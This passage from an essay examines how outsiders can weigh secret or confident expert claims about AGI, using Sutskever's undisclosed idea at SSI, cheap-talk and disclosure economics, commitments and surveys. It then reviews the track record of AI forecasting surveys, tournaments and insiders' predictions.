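The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts without being able to follow their reasoning. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) he listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

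- the arguments the experts give and how they answer each other
- whether other experts agree
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

When experts keep an idea secret, others can't assess the arguments for it or agree with it. Many researchers share Sutskever's view that something is missing, but they can't endorse his answer because he hasn't disclosed it. Goldman added that agreement is not evidence if people would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, as a guru's disciples would. Praise from an investor that has just bought into a company is similar. Sutskever's credentials are as good as anyone's, but he has a strong interest in being believed.

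Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether a predicted eclipse happens. Sutskever's excellent record makes him worth listening to, but most of it comes from backing methods that others could read about. Hinton's record was at least as good when he apparently told Axios in 2017 that the field should throw backpropagation away.

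Economists have a more exact account of why bare claims carry so little information. They call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits the sender to nothing and can't be verified. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). To adapt their main example, suppose a founder knows how good his idea is on a scale from 0 to 1. Investors consider every value equally likely and want an accurate estimate, while the founder wants them to overestimate by 0.1. If they took his numbers at face value he would always add 0.1, so they can't. The most informative arrangement that holds up has only two messages:

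- If the idea is below 0.3 he calls it weak, and investors put it at 0.15, the middle of that range.
- If it is above 0.3 he calls it promising, and investors put it at 0.65.

A founder whose idea is worth 0.3 wants investors to value it at 0.4. This is halfway between the 0.15 they infer from "weak" and the 0.65 they infer from "promising", so he has no reason to prefer either word, and founders with better ideas all prefer "promising". An idea worth 0.35 therefore gets the same description as one worth 0.95. If founders want investors to overestimate by 0.25 or more, they stop using "weak", and investors learn nothing from "promising". A founder who is raising billions of dollars probably wants them to overestimate by at least that much. Sutskever's words to Patel were more modest than this predicts.

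Another argument is that a company's silence is evidence that it has no valuable secret. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods for free will generally do so. Suppose companies have secret ideas worth anything from nothing to $10 billion, spread evenly, and investors value a silent company at the average, $5 billion. Every company with an idea worth more than that gains by proving it. The average among the silent companies then falls to $2.5 billion, so more of them prove their ideas' worth, and this continues until only companies with worthless ideas stay silent. By this reasoning, a company that has shown nothing in 29 months has no valuable idea.

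The argument fails when a company can't prove it has an idea without giving the idea away. Suppose investors value a silent company at $5 billion, and publishing lets competitors capture 60% of an idea's value. A company with a $10 billion idea would keep only $4 billion by publishing, so it stays silent, and so does every other company. If competitors could capture only 30%, the company would keep $7 billion by publishing, and the chain of disclosures would start again. With these figures, the chain starts only if competitors capture less than half of the idea's value.

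Competitors may well be able to reproduce machine-learning ideas quickly, since DeepSeek published a comparable method only four months after o1 appeared. Sutskever told Patel that even releasing a product would help competitors, because "it will be clear that something different is possible". We can therefore infer very little from SSI's silence about its method. We can infer somewhat more from its silence about results, because results would reveal less to competitors, and because Sutskever claimed that SSI had enough computing power "to convince ourselves and anyone else" that it was on the right track. People with weak results can also use trade secrecy as an excuse, as Lenat's record with Cyc shows.

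### Checking a secret without publishing it

The cheapest way is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a claim now so that the speaker can reveal it later. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. The common function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. Nobody is known to have a practical way of finding two texts with the same hash. A researcher with a secret idea would do the following:

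1. Write the idea out in full, with a prediction that others can check, such as "a network trained this way will learn to drive from 20 hours of practice".
2. Add a long random number to the end of the text.
3. Publish the hash of the text and number together, somewhere that records the date.
4. Years later, publish the text and the number, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

The random number is there because a competitor could otherwise hash a few thousand likely ideas and see whether one matched.

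Galileo did something similar in 1610 when he circulated a jumble of letters that could be rearranged into a Latin sentence announcing that he had seen Saturn as three bodies. Kepler rearranged them into a different sentence, about two moons of Mars. A modern hash prevents this, because nobody can find another text that fits it. But Galileo had also misunderstood what he saw, since the two companions he reported were Saturn's rings, and a hash can't prevent that kind of error. A commitment proves that someone had an idea by a certain date, not that the idea works. It can also mislead if someone publishes hashes of fifty predictions and reveals only the one that came true. A commitment from Sutskever in November 2025 would have given listeners no more reason to believe him that day, but it would have let them check later whether he had named the right ingredient.

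Confidential review by a third party can go further, because the reviewer sees the idea and the experiments. But the company chooses who looks and what they see, unless the law gives reviewers a right of access, as some audit rules might. Nvidia reviewed SSI's research in this way. Nvidia has people who can judge the research, but it also sells the computers that SSI needs, whereas Britain's cybersecurity agency had no such stake in the cryptographic findings. Nvidia announced its verdict in a press release with SSI and didn't say what it had seen.

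The agency may also have had an easier job. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that a full attack is extremely easy to verify. The one on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so its finders can share the code and anyone can watch it recover keys and sign messages. A small speed-up, like the AES result, is much harder to check. A machine-checked proof helps, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem is stated correctly.

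A new principle of learning would be even harder to judge, because the reviewer would see small experiments and have to guess whether the principle would work at scale. Even Papert, a highly competent reviewer, misjudged backpropagation this way.

Staff at large companies are another source of evidence. Many researchers at a company know roughly what it has found, and a survey can ask them privately for probabilities and dates instead of relying on the chief executive. Staff may fear that their employer will identify them, but survey designers can protect them with a method that goes back to the statistician Stanley Warner (1965). In one version, each person privately flips a coin, then answers yes if it lands heads and answers honestly if it lands tails. Suppose 200 researchers are asked whether their company has an unpublished method that they think AGI requires, and 120 say yes. About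 100 of those answers come from the coin, so about 20 of the other 100 researchers, or 20%, answered yes honestly. The employer can't tell from a yes whether the person meant it or the coin landed heads.

The protection makes the answer less precise. With 200 people, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 6% to 34%, and with SSI's 50 or so, anywhere from zero to nearly half. A survey also measures only what the staff believe. Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisation with the same data often disagree about AGI. Many employees also own shares, which may bias their views. Repeating the survey every few months would probably be more useful than running it once, because a sudden jump in the figure would suggest that the staff had seen something new.

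A company can also show results and keep the method secret. In 1535 the mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia won a contest by solving thirty problems that came down to cubic equations, while his opponent solved none of Tartaglia's. Anyone could check his solutions by substituting them into the equations, so it was clear he had a method, though he kept it secret for years. OpenAI did much the same with o1, so outsiders could be sure of the ability but not of where it came from. Extra computing power, practice on similar problems or hidden human help can sometimes produce the same scores as a new idea.

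In the fairest test for SSI, an outsider would invent a skill that nobody has practised, give SSI's system and a group of people the same lessons, and compare how quickly they improve. If the system kept up with the people across many such skills, that would be strong evidence that SSI had found something, even if outsiders didn't know what. SSI would lose some secrecy, as Sutskever expects with any release. But he also told Patel that he had come to put more weight on showing AI to the public, because people can't imagine its power from essays.

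Speakers can also bet money on their claims. In December 2024, Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins. The odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure, so the bet puts a number on a belief he could have left vague. However, the sums are too small to show much about a company's secret. If being believed were worth $1 billion to a founder, and he offered to forfeit a bond if his system failed an agreed test, the bond would have to be far larger than these stakes to be convincing.

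| Founder | Chance of passing | Expected loss on the bond | Offers the bond if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a good idea | 80% | 20% of it | under $5 billion |
| Is bluffing | 10% | 90% of it | under $1.1 billion |

Only a bond between $1.1 billion and $5 billion would separate the two, and hardly any founder could pay it.

Sutskever refused Meta's offer to buy SSI in 2025, when the company was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He gave up a lot of ready money, which suggests that he is sincere, though he may also have wanted to stay independent. His co-founder Daniel Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever told Patel that Gross had gained a lot of near-term liquidity and that nobody else from SSI had gone with him. The two men presumably knew the same secrets but made opposite choices, and outsiders can't learn much from either choice about whether the ideas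 are right.

Even if Sutskever is completely sincere, his confidence is limited evidence that his ideas work. Asked at the end of the interview how he chooses ideas, he described a "top-down belief", built on beauty, simplicity and what he knows about the brain, that "sustains you when the experiments contradict you". He pointed out that a correct idea can fail because of a bug. This is a good reason to persist, and researchers needed something like it to keep working on neural networks before 2012. But it also means he might remain just as convinced if his experiments were going badly.

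### Whether investors' money counts as a bet

SSI's supporters can point to the $8 billion that investors have put into it. Those investors lose money if Sutskever is wrong, and some of them may have seen his research. But the money at risk is theirs, and Sutskever benefits from it even if his idea fails, because it funds the laboratory.

Investing in SSI also doesn't require much confidence that its research will work. Investors value its largest competitors at around a trillion dollars or more. If success would make SSI worth one trillion, a $32 billion valuation is reasonable for someone who gives it a 3.2% chance of succeeding, ignoring the years of waiting and the shares SSI will have to sell in later rounds. Venture capital firms routinely make such investments, expecting most to fail and a few to cover the losses. They may also expect to sell to a company like Meta long before anyone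 knows whether the research works.

Some of SSI's investors also earn money from it in other ways. In April 2025 Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that both companies had invested, in the same week that Alphabet announced a deal to sell SSI access to its AI chips. Nvidia's $5 billion investment came with priority access to its newest systems, so SSI will presumably spend some of that money on Nvidia's products. The investment also gives Nvidia a close partnership with one of the field's most famous researchers, which is valuable whatever his undisclosed idea is. SSI has not disclosed a new valuation since Nvidia invested, so outsiders can't work out what odds Nvidia accepted. An investment would be better evidence if the investor had nothing to sell to SSI, had studied the research in full, and was risking a large part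 of their own fortune at a price that made sense only if the idea was likely to work.

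## How accurate AI experts' forecasts have been

Outsiders can judge how well experts foresee progress in AI from forecasts that gave a date or a probability, many of which can now be checked against what happened. Investors' money and companies' secrets give outsiders little evidence of this.

### Scoring a forecast

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts given as probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

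For example, in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, asked two sets of people when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%. The other group, the superforecasters, had given it 2.3%. (Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.) The scores are:

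- experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84
- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Both scores are very poor. If no AI had won by then, both would have been excellent, at 0.007 and 0.0005. The superforecasters' lower forecast was the better choice only if the true chance was below about 5.5%, halfway between the two.

Forecasters can also expect their best Brier score when they report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. But a single score shows very little about a forecaster's accuracy, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

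### When expert judgement works

The psychologist Philip Tetlock used scores of this kind in the best-known study of expert forecasting, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over nearly two decades, he asked 284 professional advisers and commentators on politics and economics to estimate the probabilities of future events. On average, they did little better than someone who gives every outcome the same chance. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain didn't. Specialists did hardly any better than well-read people from other fields, and simple formulas that extended recent trends beat both.

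Tetlock also found that people who explained everything by one big idea did worse than people who drew on many, and did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialty. This is some reason to doubt people who claim to know the missing ingredient of AGI, since they usually have one big idea and are forecasting years ahead in their own specialty.

Some experts do have excellent judgement, though. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they worked out together when to trust an expert's intuition, and agreed on two conditions:

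1. The environment is regular, so that what the expert can see is reliably connected with what happens next.
2. The expert has had long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Chess players meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts meet neither. Kahneman and Klein added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel sure when their account is coherent, whether or not it is true.

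AI researchers meet the conditions for some of their judgements. A researcher who guesses that a change will lower a model's loss finds out within hours or weeks whether the guess was right, and makes hundreds of such guesses in a career. The loss also follows smooth curves. Nobody gets feedback like that about AGI, since a researcher who predicted in 1990 that human-level machines would arrive by 2030 would have to wait 40 years to find out whether that one forecast was right. Forecasts of test scores a few years ahead fall in between, because their results are clear but a researcher can check only a limited number of them in a career.

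### Ninety-five predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the first well-known attempt to study AI forecasts in bulk, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had collected 257 published statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong and Sotala reported that the dates varied widely, that over a third of the forecasters predicted human-level machines 15 to 25 years after they were writing, and that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's.

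The finding about experts was a mistake. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person arrived at the prediction. Its label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who relied on their intuition and laypeople who relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Their findings about the spread of dates and the cluster at 15 to 25 years still stand because they don't depend on that column.

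These results come from a narrow sample, however. Muehlhauser went through 65 forecasts from the collection and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A member of the futurist circle had co-founded the institute that paid for the search, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. The search found only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Patterns in this collection may therefore mostly reflect whose forecasts were easy to find.

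AI experts' forecasts may also be no worse than those in other fields. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A later panel of eight judges found about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser, in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), concluded that Kahn and Wiener had probably expected 90% to 95% to come true, which would make them very overconfident. Their misses included months-long human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

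### Asking the researchers

Surveys avoid the problem of who happens to publish a forecast, though not the problem of who answers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run three large ones, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, among people who had published at leading AI conferences. Each asked about human-level AI in two ways. Half-way odds came out at these dates:

| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can take over every occupation |
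|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast in the first column moved by one year over six years, then by 13 years in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results from 2,778 researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues could not explain the gap between the columns. They suggest that people may have thought differently about the second question because they had first considered surgeons, truck drivers and other occupations one by one.

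A smaller change, to the format of the question, also had a large effect. Some people were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. Others were asked for the probability that this would happen by a fixed year, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. If researchers had a settled view of when human-level AI will arrive, the format would not have doubled the wait.

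The surveys also covered narrower milestones, which give a better test because many of their predicted dates have passed. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked 32 of them. The 2016 group did well. Six milestones arrived earlier than it expected and six later, and its middle estimate for a program that could write a high-school history essay was 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right. The 2022 group answered the same questions with six more years of evidence, but all nine milestones that Alexander counted as achieved came sooner than it expected.

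This contrast is partly due to when the forecasts were checked. Alexander was writing before 2024, the earliest date in the 2022 forecasts, so no milestone could yet have arrived later than forecast. But the other evidence against the 2022 group is strong. Eight of the nine milestones fell outside the range that respondents had been 90% sure of. Respondents expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Alexander's judges agreed that one had already reached that level in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT achieved five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

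Alexander's explanation is that respondents mostly picked a number of years that sounded right for something hard but possible, rather than forecasting a date. If people say "about six years" whenever anyone asks, their forecasts will look accurate in one survey and wrong in the next. Over the six years between the first two surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, halfway between the zero expected from stable forecasts and the six expected if respondents always gave the same number of years.

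The 2023 group also underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. It expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 22 years and to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution three years after the survey. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still used the 2023 survey as the latest large one, so nobody has measured in the same way how researchers' forecasts have changed since. They also complain that the field has too few settled forecasts to check anyone's calibration.

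Two surveys asked about ingredients as well as dates. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled 170 people from four groups, including the most cited authors in AI, in late 2012 and early 2013, just after the ImageNet result. Respondents could tick as many research approaches as they thought might contribute most to human-level machines. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by neural networks with 40%, faster hardware with 37% and large datasets with 36%. A third ticked methods that nobody yet knew. None of the three ingredients that mattered most over the following decade, neural networks, hardware and data, got a majority. The approaches people chose also bore no relation to the dates they forecast, which had a median of 2040.

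A decade later, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine that only half as much of various inputs had been available over the previous ten years. Respondents thought every input had mattered a good deal, but that progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen less, and least if researchers had put in less effort or algorithms had improved less. Explaining past progress is easier than forecasting it, but their answer is closer to Amodei's list than to the 2013 poll.

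### Experts against professional forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks, and this is how likely each group had thought the result that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
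| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, though still badly. They were closer because they expected faster progress, and AI went fast. Climate experts also expected faster progress in their field than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts less accurate. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air reached a sixtieth of the experts' forecast. The AI results therefore don't show that experts know things about their own field that good generalists miss.

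Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. As in Tetlock's study, a formula that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change both beat the individual forecasters. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts. The institute also found that people who did well on short-range questions did not share a view of the long-term risks, so accuracy about a test score in 2024 is little help in deciding whose view of 2050 to trust. The next questions fall due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

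Forecasters on the site Metaculus had a similar record. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed 69 questions about AI that had been resolved by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

### The panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a fixed panel every month, in a project known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, which includes more than 330 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, about 60 superforecasters, and a sample of the public. Most of the panel's forecasts are for far less AI progress than the heads of AI companies predict.

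The LEAP panel's best test so far concerns the Millennium Prize problems. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave nearly the same figures. OpenAI published its proof a year later.

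In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, later reported to be Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. Panellists with high forecasts often cited this in their written reasons. Those with low forecasts mostly left it out or dismissed it as company talk, and some argued that such problems needed "entirely new architectures". One expert preferred the view of the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

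Hassabis said that one of the Millennium Prize problems might be solved within a year and a half. He was off by about two months, though the proof came from a different company. The president was proved wrong within 15 months. So a careful reader of that panel in 2025 would have been right to give an insider's claim more weight than most panellists did. Anyone could check Hassabis's forecast, whereas Sutskever's hints about his idea were not as definite.

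One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, did take it seriously. He settled on a 40% probability by 2030, twice the panel's figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that much of his work on the question was deciding whether Hassabis was "a serious person or not".

Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because of the Clay institute's rules, not because of anything about AI. The question counts a problem as solved only when the institute recognises the solution, and its rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, so nothing published after 2025 can qualify by the end of 2027. A forecast of 2% will therefore almost certainly score an excellent Brier score of 0.0004, although AI has already done what most people would take the question to mean. The 2030 question is also still open because recognition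 can be slow. The institute took more than seven years to recognise the one solution it has rewarded.

The panel forecast AGI again in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system existed. If they did agree, the median estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance that it would be before 2039 and a 25% chance that it would be after 2065.

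The 2050 estimate assumes that AGI comes this century, which the median forecast gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would therefore see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%) and would reach even odds only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters, who had been very cautious in 2022, gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier year, 2047.

Panellists in the same survey also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter measure than the 50% one. The 80% horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR later found that horizons were doubling every few months, so the experts' forecast was almost certainly too low.

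The panel has also had trouble with wording. One question asked panellists what share of their colleagues would describe progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, but the first report presented the answers as the probability of each kind of progress. These can differ, because someone who expects 60% of colleagues to call progress moderate may be nearly certain that it will be moderate. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

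### Nineteen per cent slower

Experts have also expected too much of AI. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each one. Before the results came in, economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the programmers themselves predicted 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

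Experience did not correct the programmers' estimates. After the trial, they still thought that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They were experts at the task and had spent months with the tools, but they never saw how long the tasks they did with AI would have taken without it. Their feedback was quick but not clear, and Kahneman and Klein required both.

METR warned at the time that the result might not apply to other programmers or later tools, and it probably doesn't. In a follow-up that began in August 2025 and was reported in February 2026, returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, although the margins of error for both included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. Even so, the follow-up and METR's November results on coding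 suggest that the experts of 2025 were right that AI would speed programmers up, but wrong that it had already done so for those in the first trial.

### The record of the insiders

Shane Legg has the longest consistent record among the people building these systems. In 2011, soon after co-founding DeepMind, he told Kruel in an interview that human-level machine intelligence had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Fifteen years later, he still gives a 50% chance by 2028 for what he calls "minimal AGI". He traces his view to reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil around 2001 and concluding that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially, and that methods able to use them would become very valuable. He publicly identified the right ingredients a decade before the ImageNet result.

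Legg's forecast looks far better than the 2012–13 poll's middle estimate of 2040, because machines now do much of what he described. It will still be hard to score, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Only his 10% forecast for 2018 has been settled, and it scored 0.01. His target may also have shifted, since "roughly human-level" in 2011 may not mean the same as "minimal AGI" now. Kruel interviewed enough people that one of them was likely to look right by chance. This matters less for Legg than for most, because he acted on his view and gave a reason for it.

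The journalist Matthews makes a broader case in *The AI people have been right a lot*. In 2015 he attended a conference where many people were already preparing for transformative AI, and he wrote that they were being distracted by a technology that didn't exist. He now thinks he was plainly wrong. Several of the people he met went on to do important work in the field, and some from the same circle have since made good short-range forecasts. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, which many people thought was wild. By the time Matthews wrote the article, spending was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion.

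Matthews acknowledges that the Extropians, futurists of the 1990s, often made forecasts that went badly wrong, and he still doubts some of the stronger claims he hears. He also works for a philanthropic funder that has long supported people worried about AI. The larger problem is that he is looking back at a group that turned out to be right. In 1965 the people who took AI most seriously were Simon, Minsky and their colleagues, and a reader who trusted them for that reason would have waited decades. Lenat also took AI seriously enough to commit his whole career to Cyc.

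Two recent scorecards of insiders' forecasts seem to contradict each other. One of them, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks that anyone who expected the progress leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well. His own forecasts from March 2025, which critics had called hype, underestimated progress.

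But AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions by prominent figures had come true, the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses were:

- Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, because machines would outdo them within five years
- Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code
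- Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025

The ledger is anonymous and collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it is likely to include many bad ones. It also counts a forecast as wrong if the event comes late, while Todd considers how late it comes. Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic, and agents were doing a great deal of OpenAI's research work by mid-2026, so by Todd's measure both men's predicted dates were months too early. Hinton made a different kind of mistake. He knew as much as anyone about recognising images, but radiologists do much else, and hospitals still employ them.

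### Too early, then too late

The first generation of AI experts, including Simon and Minsky, erred almost entirely by being too optimistic. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would surpass people around 1978. In 1965 he thought this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his guess eight years before.

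Researchers did not forget the failure of those forecasts. In 2006, participants at a Dartmouth College conference for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the votes. Of 123 people, nine said within 25 years, 50 said more than 50 years, and 50 said never. Nobody can say yet that the majority was wrong, because "every other aspect" is a high bar and the 50 years run until 2056. But the majority's confidence looks much less justified now, even though the participants included the surviving founders of the field.

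Since about 2022, experts have mostly been too pessimistic about what models can do on tests, in mathematics and in software tasks with checkable results. They have more often been too optimistic about how soon those abilities would change ordinary work, as the METR trial and the radiologists show. Applying the same discount for hype to every forecast would therefore not have corrected either error. Doubling researchers' 2023 forecast of 27 years until a Millennium Prize problem was solved would have moved the date to 2077. Halving the 39% speedup that economists forecast in 2025 would still have left a forecast that the programmers would get faster, when they got slower.

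## What the cases share, and how a forecaster should weigh a claim

No fixed discount would have corrected the experts' errors, so a forecaster has to weigh each claim separately. Earlier cases offer some guidance on how such claims go wrong. This table gives short answers to the four questions for each case.

| Case | Part of what later worked? | Enough? | On time? | Public grounds at the time |
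|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (Simon, Newell, Minsky) | Yes, with far more brute force than they wanted | No. Machines also needed knowledge and learning | No, by about 30 years for chess | Working programs for puzzles and logic |
| Knowledge (Lenat, Feigenbaum) | Yes, but machines got it by reading, not from people typing it in | No | No. Every date Lenat missed was too early | A clear argument in 1985, very little later |
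| Neural networks (Rosenblatt, Hinton) | Yes | Not until researchers could train hidden layers and had big datasets and fast chips | Decades for Rosenblatt's hopes, three years for the 2012 forecast of better image recognition | Thin in 1958, a hard public test in 2012 |
| Scaling (Amodei, Altman) | Yes | So far, with reinforcement learning and tools. Unsettled for AGI | Usually late by months | Published curves and outside tests |
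| Lists of gaps (Marcus, Chollet, LeCun, Sutton) | The gaps were real, but only Chollet's remedy earned partial credit | Unknown. LeCun's and Sutton's remedies are untested at scale | Few dates. Models improved faster than Marcus and Chollet expected | Published arguments, and a test in Chollet's case |

Sutskever's undisclosed idea has no row because outsiders can't answer the first three questions about it.

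In every row, someone was right about an ingredient or a gap. Only the scaling camp can still claim that its list was complete. The early speakers who gave dates for general intelligence were wrong by decades.

Part of this pattern is just logic. A claim that certain ingredients will produce AGI by 2030 is right only if those ingredients matter, nothing else is necessary and the work finishes by 2030. Fewer claims can meet all three conditions than can meet the first, however good the experts are. The cases add only the size of that difference, which has been very large.

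Experts misjudged completeness so often partly because a missing ingredient is hard to see until the others are in place. Newell and Simon didn't see how many patterns a chess program needed until search worked, and researchers couldn't find out how much data deep networks needed until they had backpropagation. At each stage, the people who had just filled one gap were the best informed, but they still couldn't see the next one.

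The speakers' evidence was usually sound, but it supported a narrower claim than the one they made. The Logic Theorist's proofs were real, for example, but showed little about general intelligence.

### The case that fits worst

Someone who had learned from the first three rows to ignore confident insiders would have done badly after 2020. Matthews made that mistake in 2015. He reasoned that if AI were about to matter so much, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for the shock, and neither was happening. Their inaction would have been good evidence if those institutions had been looking carefully, but he now thinks they were poor at prediction or had little reason to try. He also distrusted arguments that required several leaps of imagination, but in 2015, before anyone had invented the transformer, any argument for transformative AI almost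 had to require them.

Some people from the circle he dismissed have also done well on short-range questions, where luck is easier to rule out. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made forecasts about AI in 2025 that Matthews calls very accurate. Their main error was to expect AI companies to earn much less than they did.

The scaling case still fits the pattern in two ways. Nobody has shown that the list is complete, and the leaders' dates have mostly been too early. Simon's chess forecast was off by a factor of four, and by Todd's rule of thumb, what company leaders promise within six months can take three times as long. These errors are similar as multiples, but the recent ones amounted to only months because the promises were short-term. A good record on six-month promises is therefore weak support for a forecast ten years out.

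Hassabis's forecast about a Millennium Prize problem did better than the rule, but it concerned one that his own team was working on. Working on a specific problem comes much closer than forecasting AGI to providing the regular feedback that good intuition requires.

### Why the table is not a base rate

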